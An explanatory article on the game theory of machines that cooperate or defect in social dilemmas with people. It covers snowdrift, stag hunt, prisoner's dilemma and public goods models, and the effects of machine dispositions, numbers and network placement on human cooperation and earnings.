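# Should AI agents be designed to cooperate or defect in social dilemmas with people?

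## What is a social dilemma, and what choice does the designer face?

A social dilemma is a situation where each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all of them do better if all cooperate. Keeping to a fishing quota, paying for a shared resource and giving way in traffic can all be social dilemmas. Researchers study them mainly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of that work concerns dilemmas between people, but increasingly one of the parties is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a program that sets prices or an automated account on a social platform. The machine's designer has to decide in advance how it will act when the selfish choice and the helpful choice differ.

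Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, describe a simple case. A broken-down truck narrows a road, and two cars approach the gap from opposite sides. Both can pass safely if both slow down. A driver who expects the other to slow down can save time by pushing on, which forces the other to brake. If both push on, both have to stop, and getting past each other takes longer than if both had slowed from the start.

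To *cooperate* is to take the action that serves the group, here slowing down. To *defect* is to take the action that serves oneself at the others' expense, here pushing on. Both words describe only conduct. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, define cooperation the same way and add that the word therefore doesn't imply that a machine has a person's motives. A *machine* is any artificial agent that makes its own moves in the game. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, define it about as broadly, from programs that follow a few if-then rules to models that learn from data as they run.

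### Three games for two players

Two players with two possible moves can reach four outcomes. The letters stand for what the player on the left earns in each.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R | S |
| **Player defects** | T | P |

In *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2024) list the conditions that make such a game a social dilemma. Each player must get a higher payoff from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection (R > P) or from cooperating alone (R > S). Two cooperators must also have a higher total payoff than a cooperator and a defector (2R > T + S). Finally, players must have some reason to defect, which may be greed, when defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating (T > R), or fear, when defecting against a defector gives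 a higher payoff than cooperating (P > S).

The prisoner's dilemma contains both greed and fear, the snowdrift game only greed, and the stag hunt only fear. The next table gives the ordering for each game and the points, worth two cents each, that participants could earn in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021). A player's *best reply* is the move that earns them the most, given what the other player does.

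| Game | Ordering | Points for R, S, T, P | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 70, 0, 100, 30 | Defect | Defect |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | 70, 20, 100, 0 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 100, 0, 50, 50 | Cooperate | Defect |

(In this stag hunt T and P are equal, because a defector gets a safe 50 whatever the other does.)

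The games are named after stories. *Why humans might help strangers* describes the snowdrift game as two drivers stuck behind a drift that blocks the road for both. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A stag is worth far more than a hare, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. The prisoner's dilemma comes from a story about prison sentences that Albert Tucker told to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

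A modest change in payoffs can change which game a real encounter resembles. Karpus and colleagues model the encounter at the truck, where two drivers who both push on lose some time, as a prisoner's dilemma. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, used a single-lane road on which two cars that both go straight will crash. A crash is worse than giving way, so P falls below S and the encounter becomes a snowdrift game, also called chicken. Against a car that never yields, a driver does best to push on at the truck but to swerve on the single-lane road. This difference is consistent with a review by Yasseri and colleagues, who find that AI neither consistently erodes nor consistently strengthens cooperation, and that its effect depends partly on the strategic structure of the interaction.

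Players often have to choose without knowing the other's move. Suppose the other cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns qR + (1 − q)S on average, and defecting earns qT + (1 − q)P. These are equal when

q = (P − S) / (R − S − T + P).

With the points in the table, this tipping point is 0.4 in the snowdrift game, and cooperating is the best reply when q is below it. In the stag hunt it is 0.5, and cooperating is the best reply when q is above it. The prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point because defecting earns 30 points more at every q. In a large population whose members meet at random, q is the share of cooperative moves among everyone a person might meet, including machines. A designer who adds machines therefore shifts q. Defecting machines lower it, so in theory they could lead people to cooperate more in a snowdrift game.

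A *Nash equilibrium*, or *equilibrium* for short, is a combination of moves in which no player would gain by changing only their own move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. The stag hunt has an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and a worse one in which everyone defects, and the difficulty is getting players from the worse one to the better one. In the snowdrift game, a pair is in equilibrium when exactly one player cooperates. When a large population plays the snowdrift game with the points above, cooperation settles at 40 per cent of moves, because players would score more by defecting if the share were higher and by cooperating if it were lower.

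Equilibrium only roughly predicts what people do. In 2021 experiments by Karpus and colleagues, participants played a single round against an anonymous person. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a purely self-interested player would never cooperate, 49 per cent did, compared with 69 per cent in the snowdrift game and 86 per cent in the stag hunt. Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that norms of reciprocity and fairness lead people to cooperate when they would gain more by free-riding. People do not necessarily apply these norms to machines.

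### Groups: the public goods game

Many dilemmas involve more than two parties. The standard model is the *public goods game*. In an experiment reported in *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, each member of a four-person group received 20 units of money and either kept it all or paid it all into a group account. The experimenters multiplied the amount in the account by 1.6 and divided it equally among all four members, whether or not they had paid in.

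A contribution of 20 becomes 32 and returns 8 to every member. The contributor gets only 8 back and so loses 12, whatever the others do. Each member ends with 32 if all four contribute and with 20 if nobody does. If only one member doesn't contribute, that free-rider ends with 44 and the three contributors end with 24 each.

The dilemma exists as long as the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players, a condition that *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* also states. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, give the payoffs for a player with k neighbours, a stake of 1 and a multiplier r. If N of the neighbours cooperate, a cooperator earns r(N + 1)/(k + 1) − 1 and a defector earns rN/(k + 1). The defector therefore earns 1 − r/(k + 1) more, however many neighbours cooperate.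 In this respect the game is a prisoner's dilemma for groups, and filling the group with cooperative machines does not change each person's incentive to free-ride.

### Repeated play, and how people change

In a *one-shot* game the players meet once. In a *repeated* game they meet again, so they can respond to earlier moves. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* models this with a fixed probability δ that another round follows, which makes the game last 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma plays *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Steady cooperation then earns 70 points every round, while steady defection earns 100 once and 30 in each later round. Cooperation earns more in total when δ exceeds 3/7, or when the game lasts more than 1.75 rounds on average. The folk theorem is a general result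 that covers such cases. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* explains that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though it never is in the one-shot game.

Repetition also lets drivers take turns. In the single-lane game of Shirado and colleagues, reaching the goal is worth b and swerving costs c, whether or not the other car swerves too. A pair earns 2b − c in a round when one car yields and only 2b − 2c when both do. Alternating is therefore better for the pair than constant mutual politeness. (Strictly, this version fails the condition 2R > T + S, so some real encounters on the road fit the textbook definition only loosely.)

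Evolutionary game theory assumes that people gradually adopt behaviour that seems to work, whereas few models assume that they calculate best replies. Research on machines relies on two versions of the evolutionary assumption. In one, *replicator dynamics*, people adopt whichever behaviour has the higher payoff, so the share who cooperate grows or shrinks in proportion to the difference in payoff between cooperating and defecting. In the model of Guo and colleagues, machines affect those payoffs because people interact with them, but people do not copy machines.

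Under *pairwise imitation*, a person picks another player at random, compares earnings and copies that player's move with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−K × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

K is the strength of imitation. When K is zero, the person tosses a coin to decide whether to copy someone. When K is large, the person nearly always copies a better earner and hardly ever a worse one. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, use the same rule for a population of people alone and add a small chance that a person switches at random. Guo and colleagues let people imitate machines as well as one another. If K is zero in their equations, payoffs don't matter and the human cooperation rate drifts toward the machines' rate in any game. A defecting machine in a snowdrift game can therefore encourage cooperation by making it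 the higher-payoff choice, but also discourage it by giving people a defector to imitate.

### The dispositions open to a designer

A *disposition* is the rule that a designer gives a machine for choosing between cooperation and defection. A machine with a fixed disposition ignores what others do. It may always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate with a constant probability, which Guo and colleagues write as φ. They call a machine cooperative if φ is at least one half and defective otherwise, so a "defective" machine in this literature need not defect every time. Always cooperating can defeat the machine's purpose. For example, *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes how a vehicle that yields to every pedestrian can end up frozen in place.

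Conditional dispositions depend on what others do. The best known, tit-for-tat, won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, as *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* recounts, but it does poorly in noisy conditions because one mistaken defection can set off a run of retaliation. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, describe a wider family of "partner" strategies. A partner never defects first, and it responds to the other player so that full cooperation is that player's best reply.

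Such rules need repeated meetings, or at least some record of how a person has behaved. Hintze and Adami propose a conditional rule for one-shot group games, in which each machine cooperates with the same probability as the person at the centre of the group. They set the two probabilities equal in their model, but a real machine would have to observe or predict the person's inclination to cooperate, which is much harder.

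A rule can also depend on who the other party is. Hintze and Adami imagine a carmaker whose cars are especially accommodating to cars of the same brand, as advertising. They also consider letting the machines' owners or users choose the setting, in which case the designer decides who gets to make that choice.

### Three goals

Whether a disposition to cooperate or defect is good depends on the designer's goal. One possible goal is to raise the *human cooperation rate*, the share of people's moves that are cooperative. Machines' moves do not count toward it. For example, if 20 of 50 people cooperate, the rate is 40 per cent. If 50 machines that always cooperate are added and no one changes their behaviour, 70 per cent of all moves are cooperative, but the human cooperation rate is still 40 per cent.

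Another goal is to raise the *human payoff*, what people earn on average. A third is to serve the machine's owner. Karpus and colleagues point to encounters with machines that other people use as tools, as when a cyclist meets someone else's automated car. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that designers typically build market algorithms to benefit the owner without regard for others, although others sometimes gain too.

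The points in the earlier table show how much these goals can differ. Suppose a person plays only against machines, knows how they are designed to play, and makes the choice that earns the person the most points. The machine's earnings go to its owner.

| Game | Machine's disposition | Person's best reply | Person earns | Owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always cooperate | Defect | 100 | 0 |
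| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defect | Defect | 30 | 30 |
| Snowdrift game | Always cooperate | Defect | 100 | 20 |
| Snowdrift game | Always defect | Cooperate | 20 | 100 |
| Stag hunt | Always cooperate | Cooperate | 100 | 100 |
| Stag hunt | Always defect | Defect | 50 | 50 |

In the stag hunt, a cooperating machine serves every goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither a cooperating nor a defecting machine gets the person to cooperate, but the cooperating one leaves the person much better off and its owner worse off.

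In models without machines, too, more cooperation can come with lower earnings. Han and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma in which an institution pays to reward cooperators or punish defectors, and they measured social welfare, the total payoff minus what the institution spends. When each unit spent on punishment took three units from a defector, welfare peaked at a moderate level of punishment, with about 80 per cent of players cooperating. Harsher punishment raised cooperation further but lowered welfare. When each unit spent on rewards gave a cooperator only 0.7 units, welfare peaked with about 50 per cent of players cooperating. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) notes that researchers who model outside intervention still largely overlook welfare.

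The snowdrift game is the awkward case for a designer because the cooperating machine and the one that always defects both yield 120 points in total but divide them differently. The defecting machine maximizes the human cooperation rate, but it cuts the person's earnings from 100 points to 20 and earns its owner five times as much as the cooperating machine. An owner who wanted the defecting machine for private reasons could truthfully say that it makes people more cooperative.

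## How can a defecting machine lead people to cooperate more?

A person who plays the snowdrift game only against machines that always defect does best to cooperate. But on a road or a platform, people meet a mixture of machines and other people, and few of them work out a best reply. Guo and colleagues modelled such a mixture and found that a modest number of defecting machines can bring every person in a population to cooperate. Their model is the clearest theoretical case for a *catalyst effect*, a rise in the human cooperation rate caused by defecting machines. A few lines of algebra are enough to derive the result and show how much it depends on the game and on how people learn.

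### What a person can expect from the next player

The model assumes a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. For each person there are y machines, so y = 0.4 means 40 machines for every 100 people. Each machine cooperates with the same fixed probability φ, and ρ stands for the human cooperation rate. The chance that the next player cooperates is therefore

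q = (ρ + yφ) / (1 + y).

People play each opponent once and know nothing about them, so they cannot keep one move for machines and another for people. What counts is how the two moves do on average against the whole mixture. Cooperating earns more than defecting by

advantage of cooperating = (S − P) + q(R − T − S + P).

This advantage is zero at the tipping point from the previous section, q* = (P − S) / (R − T − S + P). Adding machines changes q but not q*, which depends only on the payoffs.

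Under replicator dynamics, ρ changes at the rate

ρ(1 − ρ) / (1 + y) × advantage of cooperating.

So ρ rises while cooperating has the advantage and falls while defecting has it. It stays where it is if everybody cooperates, if nobody does, or if q equals q*. Setting q equal to q* and solving for ρ gives

ρ* = q* + y(q* − φ).

Machines that cooperate less often than q* raise ρ*, and machines that cooperate more often lower it. People's behaviour settles at ρ* in the snowdrift game but moves away from it in the stag hunt, so the same machines have opposite effects in the two games.

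### The snowdrift game, with numbers

Guo and colleagues set R = 1 and P = 0 throughout, and their main snowdrift example has S = 0.5 and T = 1.2. The advantage of cooperating is then 0.5 − 0.7q, which is zero at q* = 0.714. On a single-lane road with these payoffs and no machines, 71.4 per cent of drivers would give way.

Suppose we add 40 machines that never give way for every 100 people. At first people behave as before, so q, the chance of meeting someone who gives way, drops from 0.714 to 0.51. People who push on are now more likely to collide, and giving way earns 0.14 more than pushing on. People therefore switch to giving way until q returns to 0.714, which, with this many machines, happens only when every person gives way.

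Machines that always give way have the opposite effect. Adding the same number of them first raises q to 0.8, so pushing on becomes the better choice and human cooperation falls to 60 per cent. At 250 such machines per 100 people, the machines alone keep q at 0.714, and no people cooperate.

| Machines per 100 people | Their disposition | Human cooperation rate | Cooperative share of all moves |
|---|---|---|---|
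| None | – | 71% | 71% |
| 20 | Always defect | 86% | 71% |
| 40 | Always defect | 100% | 71% |
| 100 | Always defect | 100% | 50% |
| 40 | Always cooperate | 60% | 71% |
| 250 | Always cooperate | 0% | 71% |

Until human cooperation reaches 100 per cent, people's extra cooperation offsets the machines' defections, so the chance that the next player cooperates does not change, as the last column shows. People's average earnings depend only on q, so they do not rise either. Once all the people cooperate, adding more defecting machines reduces overall cooperation and makes the road worse.

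How many defecting machines it takes to reach full human cooperation depends on the payoffs. The minimum is

y = (T − R) / (S − P),

which is the gain from defecting against a cooperator divided by the gain from cooperating against a defector. In the example this is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. In the snowdrift game that Karpus and colleagues gave their participants, it is 30 / 20, so it would take 150 defecting machines for every 100 people. Guo and colleagues list among their highlights that a minority of machines drives full cooperation. In the snowdrift game this is true only when the temptation to defect is smaller than the cost of a clash between two defectors, measured against giving way.

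With 40 machines per 100 people, machines would make up 29 per cent of all players. To justify studying such large numbers, Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that machine accounts produce about 32 per cent of tweets. That figure covers posts on one platform and is weak evidence of the share of machines on roads or in markets, which may be far lower or, in automated trading, far higher.

The machines need not defect every time. Suppose they cooperate with probability φ, and people would meet cooperation with probability q* if there were no machines. If φ is below q*, getting everyone to cooperate requires (1 − q*) / (q* − φ) machines per person. In the example, this comes to 47 machines per 100 people if the machines cooperate 10 per cent of the time, 133 if they cooperate 50 per cent of the time and 250 if they cooperate 60 per cent of the time. The paper classes machines that cooperate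 60 per cent of the time as cooperative, but they still raise human cooperation because people in this game would otherwise meet cooperation 71 per cent of the time. With four machines per person, everyone cooperates if φ is at most 0.64, some people cooperate if it is between 0.64 and 0.89, and no one does if it is at least 0.89.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people cannot tell machines from people. If they could, and knew that the machines always defect, they would cooperate with every machine and treat one another as they did before the machines arrived, with 71 per cent cooperating. At 40 machines per 100 people, the human cooperation rate would rise to about 80 per cent, but the whole increase would come from people giving way to machines. A carmaker whose cars were easy to recognize could produce this kind of catalyst effect without making anyone more considerate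 toward other people.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma does not respond

In the prisoner's dilemma that Guo and colleagues use, S is −0.2 and T is 1.3. The advantage of cooperating is then −0.2 − 0.1q, which is negative whatever q is. Human cooperation therefore dies out however many machines there are and however they behave. The machines affect only how fast this happens. With these payoffs, cooperating machines increase what a person gains by defecting.

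The public goods game has the same property, since a free-rider's gain does not depend on how many others contribute. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) applies this to a *committed minority*, a small group whose members never change their position. If its members only contribute, they do not change anyone else's incentives. However, people in the model also share opinions with their neighbours on a network. When the 15 most central members held and shared opinions in favour of cooperation, the whole network came to cooperate. A machine that joins the discussion could therefore affect cooperation in games where its moves alone do not, although the model assumes that people are open to persuasion.

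### Why the stag hunt reverses the result

With S = −0.2 and T = 0.6, the game is a stag hunt, and the advantage of cooperating is −0.2 + 0.6q, which grows as q rises. Each additional cooperator therefore makes cooperation more attractive to the rest, so the population moves away from ρ*, whereas in the snowdrift game each one makes it less attractive and the population moves back toward ρ*. If more than ρ* of the people in a stag hunt cooperate at the start, everyone ends up cooperating, and if fewer do, everyone ends up defecting.

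Without machines, ρ* is one third. Adding 25 cooperating machines per 100 people halves it, so a population where a fifth of people cooperate at the start would reach full cooperation instead of collapsing. With 50 such machines, ρ* falls to zero, and the population reaches full cooperation as long as at least a few people cooperate at the start. Defecting machines raise ρ*. With 100 of them per 100 people, two thirds of people would have to cooperate at the start for the population to reach full cooperation, and with 200, cooperation collapses however many people cooperate at the start.

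A designer therefore has to know which game people are playing, which can be hard to tell from outside. Someone who mistook this stag hunt for a snowdrift game and introduced two defecting machines per person would destroy the cooperation they meant to encourage. Someone who made the opposite mistake and added 2.5 cooperating machines per person to the snowdrift example would also end human cooperation.

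Cooperating machines may do some harm as well as good in stag hunts with more than two players. *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied such games with *zealots*, players who always cooperate. A minority of zealots made it easier for cooperation to start but lowered the level at which it settled. This is plausibly because a group that already has enough cooperators gains little from one more, so its other members face something like a snowdrift game.

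### When people copy each other, and the machines

Replicator dynamics assumes that people respond to any difference in earnings and never copy a machine. Pairwise imitation relaxes both assumptions. At an imitation strength (K) of 1, a person who sees someone earning 0.5 more copies them 62 per cent of the time. At K = 100, a person almost always copies someone earning just 0.05 more.

Machines have a built-in advantage in this process, because people can copy them but they never copy anyone. Human cooperation stops changing when as many people switch to cooperating as switch away from it. In the equations of Guo and colleagues, this happens when

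(ρ + yφ)(1 − ρ) × e^(K × advantage of cooperating) = ρ(1 − ρ + y(1 − φ)).

The exponential term contains the effect of payoffs, and the other terms reflect how often people come across each move. When K is small, the exponential is close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on how common each move is. Solving this equation for the snowdrift example, with 40 machines per 100 people, gives the following human cooperation rates.

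| | Replicator dynamics | K = 100 | K = 10 | K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Machines always defect | 100% | 95% | 79% | 19% |
| Machines always cooperate | 60% | 61% | 69% | 100% |

Under strong imitation the catalyst effect survives almost intact. It shrinks as K falls, disappears at a K of about 6 and then turns into a large loss. At K = 1, the very machines that bring everyone to cooperate under replicator dynamics leave fewer than one person in five cooperating, because they supply a constant stream of defections to copy. Guo and colleagues found the same reversal with machines that cooperate 10 or 90 per cent of the time. (One sentence of their paper attaches the labels "cooperative" and "defective" to these two settings the wrong way round, but the definitions elsewhere in the paper are clear.)

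With weak imitation, cooperating machines do better than defecting ones in all three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, machines that always cooperate bring everyone to cooperate if there are more than e^(K(T − R)) − 1 of them per person. For T = 1.3, this takes 35 machines per 100 people when K = 1, but 19 machines per person when K = 10, so even a moderate sensitivity to payoffs makes full cooperation impractical.

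The case for a defecting machine in the snowdrift game thus depends on how closely people's behaviour follows payoffs. In experiments, people often fail to copy someone who earns more, so designers should be cautious about assuming a high K. K may also differ between settings. A commuter who drives the same road every day gets plenty of feedback about which choices work best, whereas someone who visits a platform occasionally may just do what others seem to do. Guo and colleagues had no data from human participants, and they call for experiments to test their predictions.

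### Related models of committed players

Part of the snowdrift result predates the work on machines. In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) added zealots, who always cooperated, to a population that learned by pairwise imitation. In the snowdrift game, which they call hawk-dove, more zealots led everyone else to cooperate less when payoffs mattered a great deal and more when they mattered little. In a stag hunt with 10,000 players, cooperation among the others jumped from almost nothing to 100 per cent once zealots made up about 15 per cent of the population. Guo and colleagues instead added players who mostly or always defect, and these players produce the catalyst effect.

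*Small Bots, Big Impact* (Sharma, Guo and colleagues, 2023), by members of the same group, studies a prisoner's dilemma in which players can opt out for a small, safe payoff. Without bots, everyone in a freely mixing population eventually opts out. Bots that always cooperate changed this by making it more worthwhile to take part. Cooperation then took over when imitation was weak, but defection took over when it was strong, because the bots were easy to exploit. Bots that always defect had no effect on the emergence of cooperation, and bots that chose at random among cooperating, defecting and opting out helped less than cooperating ones.

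Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, tested whether the results depend on the usual assumption that each person is either a cooperator or a defector. They compared it with two alternatives. In one, people cooperate to some degree, as when they decide how much to invest. In the other, each person cooperates with a certain probability each round. When everyone could meet everyone, bots that cooperated 90 per cent of the time raised human cooperation under all three assumptions, as long as imitation strength stayed below about 100. Above that level they made no difference. The threshold is high compared with the figures for the snowdrift game because defecting gained a player only 0.1 in these runs, so payoffs had little influence at any given imitation strength.

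Repeated play changes which committed players are useful. *Impact of Committed Minorities*, a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reports that a minority of unconditional cooperators can bring about full cooperation when imitation is weak. When imitation is strong, the players who can do this are conditional ones, who use tit-for-tat or an extortion strategy, which takes more than an equal share of the gains from cooperation. This is consistent with the one-shot models, in which a machine with a fixed disposition cannot bring about cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma among people who closely follow payoffs. A machine that responds to people's conduct can change which choice gives them the higher payoff.

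### Networks, and where the machines sit

Everything so far, apart from the opinion network, assumes that anyone can meet anyone. Most people deal with a limited set of others, so Guo and colleagues also ran simulations on three kinds of network, each with 10,000 players who had four links on average. On a *square lattice*, every player has exactly four neighbours. A *random network* links players by chance, so some have more neighbours than others. A *scale-free network* has many players with few links and a small number of *hubs* with a great many. Of the 10,000 players, 4,871 were machines, and people imitated their neighbours with K = 10.

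In these runs the catalyst effect did not appear. The snowdrift game had T = 1.4 and S = 0.5. For these payoffs, replicator dynamics predicts full human cooperation with 80 defecting machines per 100 people, and the simulations had 95 machines per 100 people. Yet on all three networks people cooperated less than they did without machines, whatever the machines' cooperation probability. Imperfect imitation alone does not explain this, because for the same payoffs and the same K, the equation for a freely mixing population gives human cooperation of about 75 per cent with always-defecting machines, up from 56 per cent without any.

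Guo and colleagues describe the lattice results as similar to those for a freely mixing population. They are similar in one respect, because human cooperation fell further as the machines cooperated more. But defecting machines still reduced human cooperation on the lattice, just by less than cooperating machines did. On the random and scale-free networks, cooperating machines reduced it less.

Two features of networks probably contribute. People on a network can copy only their neighbours, and when machines occupy half the places, they divide the people into small pockets. If everyone in a pocket comes to defect and the machines around it always defect, no cooperator remains to copy, however high the payoff from cooperating would be. Networks with hubs may also leave less room for cooperation to rise. Cardillo and Masuda found almost full cooperation in the snowdrift game on a scale-free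 network before they added any zealots, and adding them lowered cooperation on every type of network they tried.

The catalyst effect also depends on where the machines are placed. When Guo and colleagues put the same 4,871 machines in the positions with the fewest links in a scale-free network, defecting machines again promoted cooperation in the snowdrift game. When they put them in the positions with the most links, the results resembled those of random placement. This is probably because a player's earnings in these simulations add up over all its links. A hub that defects against many cooperators has high total earnings, and all its neighbours can see and copy it. A defecting machine with few links still gives its neighbours a reason to cooperate, but it earns less, so they are less likely to copy it.

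A few well-placed machines can affect cooperation more than thousands placed at random. Guo and colleagues also tried adding just ten machines to a scale-free network of 10,000 players. The machines had little effect when placed at random, but when they occupied the ten largest hubs, their probability of cooperating strongly affected what people did, above all in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a slight increase in that probability could raise human cooperation considerably.

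The effect of cooperating machines on networks also varies. In the prisoner's dilemma, Guo and colleagues found that machines raised human cooperation on all three networks, and more so the more they cooperated. But on a lattice with eight neighbours per player, Si and colleagues found that cooperating bots suppressed cooperation when people either always cooperated or always defected. The two results are compatible because they start from different levels of cooperation without bots. Cooperators on a lattice can survive by forming clusters, where they mostly meet one another. If the temptation to defect is small, these clusters sustain cooperation on their own, and bots disrupt them. If it is larger, the clusters fail anyway and bots can only help, though in the simulations of Si and colleagues they never brought human cooperation above 10 per cent. When people instead cooperated with some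 probability, the same bots raised cooperation at every level of temptation.

Sharma and colleagues also found that cooperating bots could reduce cooperation on a lattice, as defecting bots did. At the same imitation strength, cooperating bots increased cooperation in a freely mixing population. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, also attribute the harm from too many embedded agents to the disruption of clusters. The number of machines and their position in the network therefore matter as much to a designer as whether the machines cooperate or defect. A carmaker or a platform may fully control whether its machines cooperate but have little say over how many there are or where they are in the network.

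## Can machines that do harm, stand idle or extort raise cooperation?

Defecting machines can raise human cooperation in the snowdrift game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, where a person's best move does not depend on the chance of meeting a cooperator. In those games, a machine has to change something other than that chance. Researchers have modelled machines that damage the shared good, alter people's payoffs from outside the game, do nothing, or extort an unequal share of the gains from cooperation. Most of the evidence from people concerns extortion.

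### Jokers that damage the public good

Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*, added a destructive type of player to the public goods game. They named it the *joker*, after the fictional villain whose attacks drive even the mob to cooperate with honest people. A joker pays nothing in and takes nothing out, but does an amount of damage, d, that falls equally on all the non-jokers in the group. Groups of n players form at random. With a stake of 1, a multiplier r, m cooperators and j jokers in the group, the payoffs are

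defector: (rm − dj) / (n − j)

cooperator: (rm − dj) / (n − j) − 1

joker: 0.

Within any group a defector still earns 1 more than a cooperator, so defectors spread at the cooperators' expense. But once everyone defects there is no public good left to share, and any damage pushes defectors' earnings below zero. Jokers earn exactly zero, so players start turning into jokers. When almost everyone is a joker, a lone cooperator earns r − 1 − (n − 1)d. If that is positive, cooperators spread again, defectors follow them, and the cycle repeats. In a large population, this requires

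n > r > 1 + (n − 1)d.

Arenas and colleagues' main example has groups of five, a multiplier of 3 and damage of 0.4. The right-hand side is then 2.6, so the condition holds. A cooperator among four jokers earns 0.4, while a defector loses 1.6. With this group size and multiplier, the damage must be between 0 and 0.5 for cooperation to survive. Without damage, nothing displaces the defectors and cooperation dies out. Above 0.5, a lone cooperator among jokers also loses, and the jokers take over permanently.

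How much cooperation the cycle yields depends on how people learn. Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012), in *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*, simulated populations of 100 under several rules of imitation. When players always copied a better earner and rarely switched at random, the population spent a third of its time cooperating, a third defecting and a third as jokers. When better earners were only more likely to be copied, cooperation prevailed almost half the time if payoffs had a small influence on copying, and about a quarter of the time if they had a larger one. When players often switched at random, most of them were defectors. So even the best case includes long periods in which nobody produces anything.

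A bigger obstacle to using this result in design is that the cycle depends on players switching strategies. Jokers in the model are players who become destructive when that gives them a higher payoff and stop when it no longer does. A designer would instead add a fixed number of destructive machines to a population of people who either cooperate or defect. Under the payoffs above, a contribution of 1 in a group with s people returns r/s to the person who made it. The damage does not affect this return, because it hits cooperators and defectors alike. With a multiplier of 3, a contribution returns 0.6 in a group of five people but 1.5 in a group of two people and three machines. Averaged over random groups of five, contributing becomes the better choice once machines make up about 41 per cent of all players.

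Harmless machines in the same places would have the same effect on cooperation and leave people better off, so a designer gains nothing from the destruction. At the 41 per cent mark, if all the people contributed, each would earn 2 on average with harmless machines and about 1.73 with machines that did damage of 0.4. The machines help only by reducing the number of people who share each contribution, and smaller groups would do that without machines, as long as the multiplier stayed the same.

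### Third-party bots that change everyone's payoffs

Indiscriminate harm can do more to raise cooperation on a network, where it need not affect everyone equally. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) models bots that don't play the game but change their neighbours' payoffs. A bot on a social platform might do this by making posts more or less visible. The bots can't tell cooperators from defectors, so each adds the same amount, β, to every neighbour's payoff, which is a bonus if β is positive and a penalty if it is negative.

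People play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Defecting gains a player g whatever the other does, so a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1 + g and the cooperator earns −g. If anyone can meet anyone, cooperation dies out just as it would without the bots, because β changes cooperators' and defectors' earnings by the same amount.

On a lattice where everyone has eight neighbours, the same bots had large effects. When g was 0.05, about 58 per cent of people cooperated without any bots. Bots that imposed a penalty of 1 kept cooperation high even when they occupied only a tenth of the places, and in one run they got everyone to cooperate. Bots that gave a bonus of 1 reduced cooperation.

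This happens because most cooperators disappear early in a run, and the rest survive in a few tight clusters. Most bots then have mainly defectors around them, so a penalty that applies to everyone falls mostly on defectors. Cooperators at the edge of a cluster start to earn more than the defectors beside them. Those defectors copy them, and the cluster grows. A bonus also goes mostly to defectors, which helps them survive.

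When g was 0.14, clusters could not survive without help. Bots that imposed a mild penalty, of less than 0.28, could sustain high cooperation if there were neither too few nor too many bots, but bots that gave a bonus of more than 0.05 could not. A designer using penalties would therefore have to get both their size and the number of bots about right, and the right values depend on the temptation to defect, which is hard to measure outside a model.

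The bots also reduce people's earnings, even when they raise cooperation. A cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours earns 8, but earns 7 if a bot replaces one of them, and 6 if the bot also imposes a penalty of 1. He and colleagues call the loss of a partner *crowding out*. It also happens with bots that give bonuses, and a bonus of less than 1 doesn't make up for the lost cooperative partner. Once cooperation is high, adding more bots mostly takes away partners, so average earnings fall while the human cooperation rate stays high.

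Penalties outperform bonuses here only because the bots can't distinguish between people. In a further model, He and colleagues let bots treat cooperators and defectors differently. What mattered for cooperation was then the difference between the two amounts, and bots that gave bonuses left people with higher earnings than bots that imposed penalties. If z is the bots' share of the population and anyone can meet anyone, their equations make cooperating the better choice when

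z × (amount for cooperators − amount for defectors) > (1 − z) × g.

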